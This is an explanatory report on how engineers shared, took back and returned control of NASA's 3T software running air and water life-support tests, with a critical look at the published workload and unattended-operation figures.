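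The new average included water that never reached the tank. Suppose the tank held 50 liters at 0.3 milligrams per liter, the PPS rejected 10 liters at 2, and the allowed average was fixed at 0.5 (all invented figures). The average would rise to 0.58, although the water in the tank would still be at 0.3. The PPS would then have to produce nearly 17 liters at 0.2 before the average fell to the limit. The change therefore made the PPS wait longer before filling the tank again. The new average was a better measure of how the system was performing than of what a crew would have drunk.

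### Weekly approval of changes

For the first month, the controls team could change the running software fairly freely. After that, it discussed changes to the control code with the water team at a weekly meeting before installing them. The changes included new procedures, such as the TOC calculation, and a flag that let staff clear the tubes by hand without triggering a shutdown. The controls team could also add information to the main display while the system was running, such as the time elapsed in the current RO phase.

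Bonasso and colleagues report that the water engineers appreciated how quickly approved changes appeared. At the meeting, the engineers could object to a change that might harm the equipment or confuse the results of a test point.

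## When and why did engineers take back control?

In the 1997 test, engineers took back control mostly for work they had planned, such as calibrating sensors, burning waste and harvesting wheat. The most serious takeover came in spring 2000, when a failing power supply repeatedly stopped the pumps of the biological water processor (BWP) and killed its bacteria. The water team switched the software off and ran the equipment by hand for more than two weeks. Less than a year later, the same team let the software run the whole water system at night with nobody in the laboratory.

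### Reasons for intervening in 1997

Schreckenghost (1999), in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, lists four kinds of situation in which people had to intervene during the 91-day test:

- uncontrollable events and novel operations
- unavailable instruments
- safety
- tactics that users preferred

Schreckenghost gives no examples, but the controls team's later papers describe cases that fit most of the list. The matches are inferred, and some cases fit more than one item.

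### The lost wheat

The clearest uncontrollable event was the loss of some of the wheat. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that crops failed because of "nutrient leaching", and that people had to plant extra wheat and adjust the nutrient balance by hand. They do not explain what "nutrient leaching" means. Nutrients may have washed out of the growing beds, or the solution recovered from old wheat, which fed one side of the chamber, may have caused the problem.

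The 3T software did not control the nutrients, so it could not have corrected the problem. It may even have made the problem harder to see for an engineer who checked only the gas concentrations. A sick crop takes up less carbon dioxide, so the software would have injected less to hold the setpoint, and the reading would have looked normal. A gradual fall in the amount of carbon dioxide injected or oxygen removed would have been the warning sign.

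Schreckenghost and colleagues cite the wheat as evidence that biological systems are more sensitive to their surroundings than physical and chemical ones, and more likely to behave unexpectedly. This matters because, they write, the software was meant to handle normal operation and "expected anomalous situations". Somebody had to anticipate a fault before 3T could respond to it, and nobody had combined a crew, a staged wheat crop and an incinerator in this way before.

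The test team also found a problem in equipment that 3T did not control. *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2004) reports that residual iodine in the drinking water was unhealthy for the crew. The team added an ion exchange bed to remove the iodine, a hardware change that control software could not have made.

### Unavailable instruments

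An instrument can be unavailable because it has broken, someone has taken it out of service, or the designers never installed one. The best-documented case from 1997 is the calibration of the oxygen analyzer.

During calibration, the analyzer sent high oxygen readings that did not reflect the air in the plant chamber. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues explain that if the software had used these readings, it would have started the oxygen concentrator when there was no surplus to remove, and the real oxygen level would have fallen below the acceptable range. Removing oxygen would not have lowered the readings, which depended on the calibration, so feedback would not have corrected the mistake.

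Engineers had to take the analyzer offline before they calibrated it. The software was working correctly but briefly had no valid measurement to act on.

A later simulation gives an example of missing equipment. Malin and Schreckenghost's *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed* (2001) describes a demonstration in which 3T ran a simulated air system with help from Livingstone, a fault-diagnosis program from NASA's Ames Research Center. If an air blower switched off unexpectedly, 3T's sequencer turned it back on. If a heat exchanger switched off, Livingstone could infer this from the air temperature, but the sequencer had to ask a person to turn it back on. In normal operation, a person also had to tell the software the heat exchanger's state.

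The software could thus diagnose the fault but not repair it. Engineers could have removed the need for a person by adding a motorized switch and a position sensor, but not by improving the diagnosis program. The same could be true of some of the 1997 interventions, but Schreckenghost does not say which instruments were unavailable.

### People in the plant chamber

The team blocked carbon dioxide injection when people were in the plant chamber. Schreckenghost and colleagues give this as an example of suspending automatic control because an activity could endanger people.

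Opening the chamber for a harvest could have endangered people even if the control software worked as designed. Outside air could have entered, and if the wheat's carbon dioxide setpoint was above the outdoor level, the reading would have dropped. The controller would then have injected more carbon dioxide into a space where people were breathing.

A safety interlock prevents an action while a certain condition holds. Schreckenghost describes interlocks that suspended "all control", not just control of one gas. This made sense because the oxygen concentrator could also have harmed people in the chamber if it had acted on a false reading.

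These accounts do not explain how the software determined that somebody was inside. Harvests were in the planner's schedule, so the software could have applied the block itself. An engineer would presumably have had to set it for an unscheduled visit, such as one to repair a leak. Schreckenghost and colleagues write that test engineers suspended autonomous control for such activities, which suggests that at least some blocks depended on people remembering to set them.

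Engineers intervened here only because of the risk to people. More reliable software would have made an accident less likely, but a test organization would probably still have wanted the gas supply blocked while staff were in the chamber.

### Preferred tactics

There is the least evidence for engineers intervening simply because they wanted the software to do something differently. Schreckenghost's list of design features includes control preferences set by the user, but the only example is preferred instruments. If two sensors measured the same gas, an engineer who trusted one more could presumably have told the software to use it. Neither this paper nor the team's accounts from 2002 and 2004 describe anyone overriding a working strategy purely out of preference.

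In the closest documented case to taking back control, engineers temporarily suspended the automatic control strategy and entered revised actions themselves. They did this to tune the strategies, which the team kept adjusting throughout both tests because it had never run biological air or water recovery for so long.

Engineers also tuned the system because 3T could only choose between stored methods. It could not create a better method or determine whether the water team would prefer a different balance between, for example, water quality and the amount of water recovered. In tuning, the engineers were partly expressing a preference and partly finding out what the procedures should have contained.

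### Routine work that still needed people

Tuning is one of four tasks that Schreckenghost and colleagues list as difficult to automate:

| Task | When people did it | Why the software did not do it | Did it interrupt automatic control? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrating sensors | When an engineer judged it necessary | The work was manual, and it was hard to determine when it was due | Yes, for control that used the sensor |
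| Connecting the incinerator's data | Every four days during parts of the 1997 test | The incinerator's own software was off between burns | No |
| Moving data logs to the archive computer | Three times a week | The computers used custom connections | No |
| Tuning control strategies | Throughout the tests | The best strategies were not yet known | Yes |

The last column, which is inferred from the team's descriptions, shows that half of these tasks did not involve taking back control. People moved logs and reconnected data because the computers around 3T did not work together well. Better connections between them would have removed both chores without changing how 3T controlled the gases.

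Calibration would have been harder to eliminate. People had to decide when a sensor had drifted far enough to need it, and then do the physical work. Software cannot easily detect a small drift in a sensor it relies on without a second measurement for comparison.

### Planned handovers and responses to faults

Malin and Schreckenghost list incineration, planting and harvesting, and calibration as the tasks that involved people in 1997. Engineers could plan all of these. With a burn every four days and a harvest about every 20 days, there would have been at most 18 burns and three or four harvests in the 75 days the software ran.

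For a burn, the software could prepare the equipment before people took over their part. Malin and Schreckenghost outline a sequencer procedure that works as follows:

1. When preparation begins, the sequencer empties an oxygen buffer tank, stops the usual transfer of oxygen, and issues a message.
2. It checks the pressure in the oxygen reservoir while the reservoir fills.
3. When the reservoir is full, it records this and issues another message.

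According to Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, saving enough oxygen took about a day, and the wheat's oxygen did not go to the crew during that time. The second message probably told engineers that they could start the incinerator. By then, the software had already put the gas supply into a known state, so the engineers could concentrate on the burn.

Schreckenghost and colleagues distinguish normal manual work, such as calibrating sensors and replacing filters, from abnormal work, such as repairing a system. Engineers can schedule normal work for a convenient time and adjust the software first, but when something breaks, they may have to work out what happened while the equipment is already being damaged.

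Clearing the BWP's nitrifier tubes began as periodic maintenance but became a response to faults when staff fell behind. The hardware and network failures in the water test always required unscheduled human intervention.

Engineers could sometimes respond to a fault without taking over. During the 1997 test, they discovered a flow controller installed with its signals reversed, so that 1 meant no flow and 0 meant flow. They wrote a control procedure that compensated for this, so the software could continue to operate the device without anyone having to reinstall it. However, anyone who commanded the flow controller directly would have needed to know that the signals were reversed.

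### The power supply failure of spring 2000

The hardest test of the water team's confidence in 3T came in spring 2000, before the full water system existed, when only the BWP and the reverse osmosis (RO) unit were running. Bonasso and colleagues report that the power supply to the computers controlling the BWP began to fail. At first, the only symptom was that the processors occasionally reset.

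Each reset changed the pump speeds to zero, so feed water stopped reaching the bacteria. When this happened after the last check of the night, at about 11 pm, staff found the colonies dead in the morning. The first loss took two weeks to repair because the team had to introduce new bacteria and wait for them to grow. The team then assigned people to monitor the control system around the clock.

The reported times suggest that the margin was narrow. If the staff arrived at 4 or 5 am, as in the later test, the bacteria should have survived unless a reset cut off their feed water within about an hour after the last check. Perhaps the staff arrived later in 2000, or the young colonies were more fragile. Either way, one visit in the middle of the night would have cut the longest gap between checks to about three hours. Continuous shifts took much more staff time, but they also gave the team a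 chance to see what was happening.

3T could not handle this failure in its usual way, because the sequencer relies on the skills to report problems and a reset stopped the processors that ran the skills. The watchdog timers the team added in 2001 were part of the skill managers on those same processors, so they would not have protected the bacteria either.

The fault was also difficult to diagnose because the system would run for days after somebody restarted the software before the next reset. Then the resets became more frequent over one weekend, and the water team took both the BWP and the RO "off controls". Every pump and valve now ran in open loop, keeping the setting a person had given it regardless of sensor readings.

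Manual control took a lot of work. Staff who kept to the RO's usual three-phase cycle would have had to change its phase about 16 times a day, watch the water level in the BWP, and adjust the pumps when the level drifted.

According to Bonasso and colleagues, the team took back control because it thought a hardware failure in the BWP or RO was far less likely than a catastrophic failure of the control system. Later experience supports this judgment. In the integrated test, hardware failures halted the system about once every two weeks, even with four subsystems running, whereas the resets in 2000 were sometimes only days apart or less. But running by hand presumably disabled the automatic shutdowns, so the people on duty were the only protection if a pump failed.

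The controls team later advised against this kind of takeover. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues consider it undesirable to turn off the control software for manual work, because this complicates the return to full autonomy. In spring 2000, the water team had little choice, since the problem was in the computers that ran the software.

#### Waiting after the repair

The controls team replaced the power supply, and the new one was still working when Bonasso and colleagues wrote their account. The water team still kept the software off for another two weeks. Bonasso and colleagues present the episode as a lesson about user acceptance, and the delay does look like a lack of confidence.

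It could also have been a sensible test of the repair. Suppose that the resets had been happening at random, once every four days on average (an invented figure). If the new power supply had not solved the problem, the chance of going 14 days without a reset would have been:

*P* = e^(−14/4) ≈ 0.03

Two weeks without a failure would therefore have been strong evidence that the repair had worked, provided the computers stayed on, but Bonasso and colleagues do not report whether they did. If the computers were off, the delay gave the team no new information about them.

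The water team kept people on shift around the clock even after the software resumed control. The team ended the shifts only when the software detected that a pump in the BWP's nitrifier had failed. Bonasso and colleagues write that this happened "two weeks later", probably meaning two weeks after the software resumed control, or about four weeks after the repair.

The failed pump was a fairly demanding test of the software. In 1999 the controls engineer had objected to the water pumps that lacked speed feedback. If the failed pump was one of these, the software must have detected the problem indirectly, probably from the pressure in the tubes.

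One detected failure is little evidence of how often the software would catch later ones, and the people on shift might have noticed the pump themselves. The detection's effect on the water team is easier to understand, because the control system had recently killed the bacteria and the team had now seen it protect the bacteria from a failure.

Bonasso and colleagues conclude that "the automation must last longer than the hardware". The part that failed was hardware, a computer's power supply, and they report no error in 3T's procedures. But this distinction would have meant little to the water team, because its bacteria would also have died if the software had failed.

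In *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, Freed, Bonasso and colleagues argue that long deployments help people trust autonomous software by giving concrete evidence of its reliability and making more people familiar with it. 3T had been controlling a similar BWP since summer 1999, so the water team already had some of this experience. That was not enough to keep the software in use during the resets, because the team still could not explain why the pumps were stopping. Without knowing the cause, they could not predict when the pumps would stop again.

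### Accepting unattended operation

Early in the project, while the hardware groups were setting their own goals, the controls team had proposed that the integrated water system run unattended 95 percent of the time, leaving 8.4 hours a week for someone to be present. Bonasso and colleagues write that the goal was meant to get the water team thinking about autonomous operation.

They do not derive the figure from a failure rate or from how long the bacteria could survive. The figure limited how much time people would spend with the equipment but not how long a fault could go unnoticed, so the system could have met the goal easily and still lost its bacteria in one night.

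In earlier tests, the life-support teams never had to decide whether to give up control completely, because people had to be present for equipment that was not automated. In the integrated water system, anyone who stayed overnight would have been there mainly to watch the software and the equipment it ran.

The water team manager was cautious about the change. When the formal test began in January 2001, the controls team could monitor the system remotely during the working week, but for the first two weeks a member of the test team had to be present overnight and on weekends, when the resets had caused damage in 2000.

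The round-the-clock shifts of 2000 had already ended by then, so the overnight requirement partly restored closer supervision. This was reasonable because two of the four subsystems had only just joined the test, and the success of the first two did not show that all four would work together.

At the end of January, the water team allowed fully unattended operation, which lasted from February 2001 until the equipment stopped. Bonasso and colleagues mention no particular event that persuaded the manager. About a month of running, with somebody present at night for at least half of it, seems to have been enough.

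The water team kept some authority when the software was allowed to run the equipment overnight with nobody required in the laboratory. Weekly approval of software changes also began after the first month, apparently at about the same time, and gave the team more say over what the software would do. Until the end of March, it remained important for test engineers to be able to intervene in detail during the day, commanding anything from a single valve to a whole subsystem.

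The controls team continued to favor gradual change in its later work. In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues (2008) describe technology for increasing automation in steps, and insist that more automation must not compromise human safety or introduce unnecessary risk. The water test had also proceeded in steps, although these came from negotiations with the water team and from accidents as much as from a plan.

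The network failure that pushed air into the water system's resin beds happened during unattended operation, probably in the first weeks after the overnight requirement ended. The water team did not bring back the night shifts. Instead, the controls team added the watchdog timers, and the system continued to run unattended.

Several differences could explain why the team reacted much more calmly than it had in 2000. Staff could repack the resin beds by hand, whereas new bacteria needed weeks to grow. The controls engineers were also checking the system remotely every six hours. Probably most important, they had traced the accident to faulty network data and had a specific remedy. In 2000, the water team had faced unexplained resets for days at a time, and running the pumps by hand was the only remedy that did not require knowing the cause.

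## How was control handed to people and returned to the software?

Engineers could take over any part of the control, from setting goals down to running a single pump, while 3T continued to control the rest. They usually suspended the automatic tasks that would interfere, then gave their own commands through the same software. To take control back, the software had to check the state of the equipment, which could have changed in the meantime. The developers generally designed a system for full autonomy and then relaxed that autonomy one tier at a time, starting from the top.

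### Intervening at each tier

According to Dorais and colleagues, the team designed the 1997 product gas transfer (PGT) software so that a person could replace any of its tiers. This also helped during development, because the team installed the software from the bottom up and people could do the work of the upper tiers until those were ready. The water engineers similarly received the interfaces that the controls team had built to test its own code.

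| What a person could change | How | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals and strategies | Set them in place of the planner | Deciding how to store and use oxygen |
| Procedures | Run one on command, or edit the stored version | Starting a reverse osmosis (RO) purge |
| The sequencer's memory | Enter or change a fact | Reporting that a neighboring subsystem is offline |
| Devices | Command one directly | Turning a valve or starting a pump |

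Schreckenghost describes a back-and-forth process for setting goals and making plans. A person gives the planner goals and preferences, and the planner produces a plan. The person then checks it for broken constraints and competing demands for resources, makes changes, and has the planner try again until the plan is acceptable. Schreckenghost presents this as the team's general approach and does not report that anyone planned this way during the 91-day test.

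When an engineer ran a procedure on command, the software still handled the details. For an RO purge, the engineer chose when it happened, and the sequencer turned the valves in the right order and checked each one. An edited procedure stayed in the library until somebody replaced it, so editing was a poor way to meet a need that would last only an hour. Schreckenghost and colleagues later proposed a separate service for temporary changes to procedures.

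Changing the sequencer's memory was a less direct way to control it. The sequencer chose its methods according to the facts in memory, so a new fact could change what it did next without anyone commanding a device. Dorais and colleagues report that the 1997 software asked engineers for laboratory results when no sensor in the equipment could supply them. The sequencer would correct a wrongly entered valve position the next time it read the valve's sensors, but it could not check a mistyped laboratory result.

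At the lowest level, Bonasso and colleagues gave the test engineers commands for individual pumps, valves and relays. These commands used the same short RAPs as automatic control, so a manual command to turn a valve also checked its position and had a time limit. Schreckenghost also lists manual activation of individual skills, which would presumably skip those checks.

The idea of taking over at different levels came partly from robotics. In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues describe a version of 3T that let the user intervene at any level of a task in which a robot arm picked up objects and put them down. They call this "traded control" because the person and the robot take turns. In life support, the person and the software more often worked at the same time on different parts of the system.

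### Rules for sharing control

Schreckenghost's design for the 1997 software had an explicit setting, manual or automatic, that engineers could change while the system was running. Without it, the software would have had to infer from a person's actions whether that person was in control, and the sequencer might have turned back a valve that the person had moved.

In manual mode, commands still went through the 3T software, which did not overwrite them. In spring 2000, by contrast, the water team took two subsystems "off controls" because it no longer trusted the computers.

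Engineers could suspend only part of the automatic control, either by blocking a single procedure or by stopping all automatic commands to a subsystem, as Schreckenghost and colleagues explain. In 1997, for example, an engineer could disable the automatic transfer of oxygen, try a different arrangement of gas flows by hand, and then return to automatic control. Meanwhile, the software could continue to supply the wheat with carbon dioxide. The wheat would also continue to produce oxygen, so the engineer had to watch the oxygen level, which the software normally controlled.

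The software's monitoring code ran separately from its control code, so it still recorded changes and issued warnings in manual mode. Malin and Schreckenghost recommend running the autonomous system continuously, even when a person is in control.

Dorais and colleagues report an earlier trial of monitoring without control. On space shuttle flights in November 1996 and February 1997, a version of 3T on the ground used data sent down from the shuttle to follow astronauts' work with the robot arm, without the crew's knowledge. The developers say it tracked the work successfully even when data dropped out or the crew skipped procedures. To monitor people, they had to write extra RAPs that looked for signs that the crew had started each procedure.

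The same separation let engineers take sensors out of the control loop. Either a person or the software could mark a sensor as offline for calibration or repair. The control software then adapted, but Dorais and colleagues do not explain how. It could have switched to another sensor if one measured the same quantity; otherwise, it would have had to suspend the control task or continue without feedback.

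People and software could also change setpoints and warning thresholds during operation. This was often the simplest way to intervene, because an engineer who wanted less carbon dioxide in the plant chamber could lower the setpoint and let the software operate the valves.

Safety interlocks, such as the block on carbon dioxide injection while people were in the plant chamber, depended on a condition in the chamber. An engineer who switched a task to manual could switch it back at any time, whereas an interlock should stay in force until the danger has passed. It is unclear whether the 1997 interlocks also blocked manual commands, though Schreckenghost's phrase "all control" suggests that they did.

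### The staff purge

The best-documented case of shared control involved the nitrifier tubes of the biological water processor (BWP). Midway through the integrated test, engineers had to purge individual tubes by hand. This purging was unrelated to the RO's purge phase and was probably the same work as the manual sloughing that the scheduler later took over.

Purging often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown (ASD) of the BWP. The shutdown procedure was working as designed, since low pressure could also mean a leak or a failed pump. Bonasso and colleagues changed the procedure so that it first looked for a flag in the sequencer's memory. They also added the words "Purge By Staff" to the main display, where an engineer could select them. A purge then went as follows:

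1. The engineer selected "Purge By Staff". The software set the flag and started a 20-minute timer.
2. The engineer purged the tube, and the pressure fell.
3. The shutdown procedure detected the low pressure and found the flag. It issued its usual warning but did not shut anything down.
4. After 20 minutes, the timer code removed the flag.
5. If the pressure was low after that, the procedure shut the BWP down as before.

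The flag suspended one action of one procedure. Engineers could instead have switched the whole BWP to manual, but they would have had to control the water level in its separator while they worked on the tubes. They could also have lowered the pressure threshold for the shutdown, but somebody would have had to remember to raise it again. The timer restored the protection even if the engineer forgot or left the laboratory.

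The timer also addressed a weakness of the ordinary manual setting, where an engineer could switch a task to manual and forget to switch it back. The developers describe an automatic return to software control only for the staff purge.

#### Analysis: when the purge and the timer did not match

Bonasso and colleagues report no problems with the flag. The behavior in the cases below is inferred from their description of the mechanism.

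Clearing a tube took several minutes. If an engineer cleared one in five minutes and ended the purge there, the shutdown would stay blocked for another 15. The developers do not mention a way to cancel the flag. A leak during those 15 minutes would produce a warning but no shutdown, and the engineer might already have left. The 20-minute window makes more sense if staff usually cleared several tubes in one visit, since they could clear four at five minutes each.

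If the purge overruns and the pressure is still low when the timer removes the flag, the BWP shuts down mid-purge. The same happens if the engineer forgets to set the flag. A shutdown is inconvenient but better than leaving the equipment unprotected, since the engineer is there to restart the BWP and the bacteria can survive for several hours without feed water.

An engineer who expected to overrun might select "Purge By Staff" again, but the developers do not describe how the software would handle a second selection. Suppose the engineer sets the flag at minute 0 and again at minute 15. If the second selection restarts the timer, the flag lasts until minute 35. If it starts a second timer and leaves the first one running, the first timer removes the flag at minute 20, when the engineer believes 15 minutes remain. The software could avoid this by storing the flag's expiry time and updating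 it with each selection.

If a tube starts to leak during the purge, while the flag is set, both the leak and the purge lower the pressure, and the shutdown procedure cannot distinguish between them. It issues the same warning the engineer expects from every purge, so the engineer may well ignore it. For up to 20 minutes, the person in the laboratory is the main protection against such a leak.

The damage would probably be limited. At the 1999 meeting about pumps for the nitrifier, an engineer mentioned a flow of 32 milliliters a minute. A leak at that rate would lose 640 milliliters in 20 minutes. The flag should not have affected the response to high pressure in other tubes, because only the low-pressure procedure checked it.

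If the sequencer stopped during the purge, the low-pressure shutdown would stop too, with or without the flag, because it was one of the sequencer's procedures. After five minutes, the watchdog timer in the BWP's skill manager would put the BWP into its protected state, even though an engineer was working on it.

If the log used for restarts included the purge flag but a restart did not restore the timer, nothing would remove the flag, and the shutdown would stay blocked until somebody noticed. The developers do not report whether the log included the flag.

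### Returning control to the software

After someone works on a machine by hand, it may be in a state that the software did not create. 3T handled this the same way it handled a restart after a power failure, by checking the actual state of each device and skipping steps that were already complete.

The published code for the RO purge can be used to work through an example. Suppose the sequencer has begun a purge when an engineer suspends it, stops the recirculation pump by hand, and turns the outlet valve to reject. When the engineer returns control, the sequencer can continue as follows:

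1. It starts the feed pump at its normal speed, if the pump is not already running that way.
2. It finds the recirculation pump stopped and skips that step.
3. It finds the outlet valve at reject and skips that step too.
4. It turns the process valve to purge.
5. It turns the outlet valve to the tank position.

The engineer does not have to tell the software which steps are complete, provided the sequencer continues the purge it had already begun. If it started a new purge, the published method would not apply, because the method's context requires the outlet valve to be open to the post-processing system. The sequencer would need another method for when the outlet valve is at reject. Returning control smoothly therefore depended partly on whether a programmer had anticipated the state in which a person might leave the system.

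Checking positions also cannot show whether a person did things in the right order. If the engineer had turned the process valve to purge while the outlet valve was still open to the post-processing system, the sequencer would have turned the outlet valve to reject and then skipped the process valve. Both valves would have ended up in the right positions, but the outlet would have relieved the pressure too late.

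Turning the sequencer off for manual work can also make its phase timer wrong. Suppose the RO stops 20 minutes into its secondary phase, and an engineer then runs that phase by hand for 40 minutes with the sequencer off. The log would return the timer to 20 minutes, although the brine had been circulating for 60. Unless another reading ended the phase sooner, the software would run it for 40 minutes too long. A sequencer left running in manual mode could have recorded the extra time, which is a good practical reason for the controls team's advice against turning it off.

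The software also could not directly detect changes to parts without sensors. Late in the test, staff released pressure through hand-operated valves along the nitrifier tubes. If somebody had left one open, the software would probably have detected the effect on the pressure but not the cause.

The software can sometimes confirm a person's work indirectly. In Malin and Schreckenghost's simulation, after a person turned the heat exchanger back on, normal control resumed only once the diagnosis program, Livingstone, reported that the fault was gone.

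### When several people give commands

Suspending a procedure kept the software from reversing a person's commands, but people could still reverse each other's. During the water test, members of the controls team told each other about manual actions by telephone and email. This can work for a small team if everyone remembers to send a message and the next person reads it in time.

One engineer might shut down the air evaporation system to replace its wick, and another might see it stopped and restart it. Both could be authorized to give these commands, and each command would be reasonable by itself. The software would need a record of whether the shutdown was deliberate and who was allowed to end it.

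The planner changed the gas setpoints in the airlock for each burn, and an engineer could change them too. The developers do not describe a rule for which change had priority. If there was none, the later change would presumably have replaced the earlier one.

These conflicts were less likely in the tests because nobody could command the equipment remotely. Test rules in 1997 and security concerns in the water test confined commands to the control room and the laboratory. Bonasso and colleagues write that restarting a subsystem from elsewhere would several times have been convenient for the controls team, or even for the manager of the water team.

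The ban required extra time and travel, but it also kept everyone who could give commands in the same place, where they could talk to each other. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how 3T would have handled commands from several people in different locations, which is how the developers expected a space crew to use it.

According to Bonasso and colleagues, remote commands would require the software to verify who was sending a command and whether that person was allowed to give it, resolve conflicts between authorized users, and quickly report what each command had done. Quick reporting is difficult for equipment that can take minutes to respond, because a remote user who sees no change may send the command again.

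The controls team began work on these problems in a follow-on project. In *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues describe an architecture in which several people work with several automated control systems remotely and at different times. Each person has a proxy, a software agent that acts for them. One of its planned services would check whether a person could give a command, resolve conflicts with other users, and reconfigure the automatic control before and after manual work. Another program would look for human actions that could harm the life-support system.

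By 2002 the team had a prototype that could notify people of events, track their tasks and record their locations, but it did not include the service for commands and authorization. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe their work on coordinating commands as preliminary, so the question of authority was still unresolved when the water test ended.

### Remembering how to take over

If the software works well, people rarely need to intervene, so they get little practice. Bonasso and colleagues expected future users to forget how to operate the interfaces because they would spend so little time at a console. They also expected people who did not watch the equipment closely to be less familiar with its normal readings. The developers did not measure how well the water engineers remembered the commands after months of unattended operation.

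The interfaces probably made this harder, because they were built for people who were testing code and already knew the RAPs and device names. Schreckenghost and colleagues cite a valve that the software calls "v0102" and the engineers call the blower valve. They recommend that displays translate such names and label a set of valve and pump settings as a mode that people recognize.

A person also has to know what the software is doing before suspending part of it. The water displays mainly showed device readings, such as tank levels and pump speeds. To find out which procedures were running, engineers in the laboratory used a log that the controls team had written to debug its code. Near the end of the test, the team put information from this log on the web for two weeks. The experiment showed that people could follow the procedures remotely, but it didn't show whether this would help them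 in an emergency, because no important faults occurred in that time.

Members of the controls team who needed help with unfamiliar parts of the system could open the skill specifications and the lead controls engineer's operating notes from the displays. Bonasso and colleagues call the notes very helpful. The notes were useful for judging the health of the control software, but someone who had to act quickly would also have needed instructions for each task.

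Malin and Schreckenghost's simulation offered instructions of this kind. A user could choose an electronic procedure, read its steps, the conditions that should hold before each one, and the effects to expect, and then carry it out from the same display. *Developing and Executing Goal-Based, Adjustably Autonomous Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) took this further with a format for procedures that a computer, a person, or a combination of the two could carry out. Someone who took over a shared procedure partway through would at least be reading the same steps the software had been following.

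## How much human work remained, and how reliable are the figures?

The developers reported that the 3T software cut the work at its console in 1997 from 112 hours a week to between 7 and 20. They published no hours for the water test but claimed that the system ran unattended 98.75 percent of the time. Neither figure has independent confirmation, and the second depends on what the developers counted as downtime, which they did not define.

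### Console hours in 1997

Schreckenghost and colleagues report that the product gas transfer (PGT) software typically needed six to eight hours of console work a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. Slides by Malin and Schreckenghost give the same hours, with a burn every 4 days and a harvest every 20. If *B* is the routine work, the average weekly total *H* is:

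*H* = *B* + 6 × 7/4 + 3 × 7/20 ≈ *B* + 10.5 + 1

| Work | Hours a week | Share of the earlier 112 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine console work | 6 to 8 | 5 to 7% |
| Planting and harvest, averaged | 1 | 1% |
| Incineration every four days | 10.5 | 9% |
| Total with regular incineration | 17.5 to 19.5 | 16 to 17% |
| Total without incineration | 7 to 9 | 6 to 8% |

The calculation assumes that one person staffed the console on each of the two earlier shifts, and that each harvest and replanting together took three hours. The exact harvest interval has little effect on the total, but the number of incinerator burns has a large effect. When the incinerator ran on schedule, it took more console time than everything else combined. It ran on that schedule only during parts of the test, so no single weekly figure describes all 75 days. The total for the whole test would be about 75 hours with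 no burns and about 205 hours with the maximum of 18, compared with 1,200 hours for two staffed shifts a day.

The reduction of more than 80 percent is large enough that a fair amount of error in these figures would not erase it. A bigger concern is that the two figures may not cover the same work. Schreckenghost and colleagues write that engineers in the earlier tests monitored "all life support systems" from the console. The 1997 hours cover only the PGT software, while other staff stayed in the control room to look after the rest of the equipment. Some of the work counted in the 112 hours may therefore have passed to other people.

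The figures are also qualified with "typically", so they leave out unusual weeks, such as those when the wheat failed. They appear to cover operating the software but not the programming and tuning that went on during the test.

It isn't clear how the routine hours were spent. Control engineers checked the system three or four times a day, or 21 to 28 times a week. If these checks filled the six to eight routine hours a week, each would have lasted 13 to 23 minutes. But people also had to move data logs three times a week and calibrate sensors, so either the checks were shorter or the total leaves out some of this work.

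The remaining work could still be too much for a space crew. The Mars plan that Dorais and colleagues cite would give a four-person crew 28 hours a week for all monitoring and upkeep. With regular incineration, gas transfer alone would take about two-thirds of that time. Much of the work that could still be saved was in the six hours spent on each burn.

### What "unattended" meant in the water test

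In the water test, one control engineer served as "prime engineer" each week. According to Schreckenghost and colleagues, the engineer checked the equipment and software three or four times a day, including weekends, and was on call to go to the laboratory. Bonasso and colleagues describe a check every six hours. The engineer could dial in to NASA's network to view the live displays, or read the logged data on a web page from a computer without the display software.

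The software had no general way to contact an engineer who was away from a display, so the engineer usually had to look for problems. The displays could sound an alarm when they lost their connection to the equipment, but this helped only if someone had a display open. Schreckenghost and colleagues write that engineers in both tests had to interrupt their regular work to check on the system because it had no notification software.

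With checks six hours apart, it would take three hours on average, and at most six, before anyone saw a fault that occurred at a random time. If the fault needed a command, the trip to the laboratory added to the delay. The longest wait was about as long as the bacteria could survive without feed water.

The developers do not report how long the checks took. Assuming ten minutes each, they would have taken between three and a half and nearly five hours a week. That total excludes the work of the laboratory staff, who replaced wicks, mixed the solutions for the waste water, and cleared the nitrifier tubes by hand for months. Schreckenghost and colleagues state that automation reduced human workload in both tests, but reported hours support this only for the 1997 test.

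The staff's presence also means that "unattended" must refer to the control system, which apparently ran without an operator 98.75 percent of the time, rather than to the laboratory. If the laboratory had been empty for that share of the time, people would have been there only 2.1 hours a week, and staff working ordinary hours would exceed that on the first morning.

### The 98.75 percent figure

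Bonasso and colleagues calculate the percentage from 6,684 hours out of a total of 6,768, or exactly 282 days. Counting back from December 25, 2001, when the last planned test point ended, gives a start date of March 19. The test restarted in March with smaller resin beds, so the percentage almost certainly covers the period from that restart to the end of the last planned test point.

Schreckenghost and colleagues apply the same figure, 98.75 percent, to a "12-month test" that ran from spring 2001 to spring 2002. The remaining 1.25 percent of a year's 8,760 hours would be about 110 lost hours instead of 84. They also changed the wording from "ran unattended", which Bonasso and colleagues use, to "operated continuously". Software can operate continuously with somebody sitting beside it, so the two phrases don't mean the same thing.

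Bonasso and colleagues add that downtime averaged about 6 hours a month, but 84 hours over 282 days is about 9 hours a month. The average depends on the length of the test, which varies between published accounts. *Planner-Based Control of Advanced Life Support Systems* (Muscettola, Kortenkamp and colleagues, 2005) gives the longest, at more than eighteen months of operation with minimal human intervention.

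| Period | Length in months | Average if the loss was 84 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 282 days behind the percentage | 9.3 | 9.1 hours a month |
| The test as Schreckenghost and colleagues describe it | 12 | 7.0 |
| Unattended operation, February 2001 to April 15, 2002 | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| The run as Bonasso and colleagues summarize it | 16 | 5.3 |
| The run as Muscettola and colleagues summarize it | over 18 | under 4.7 |

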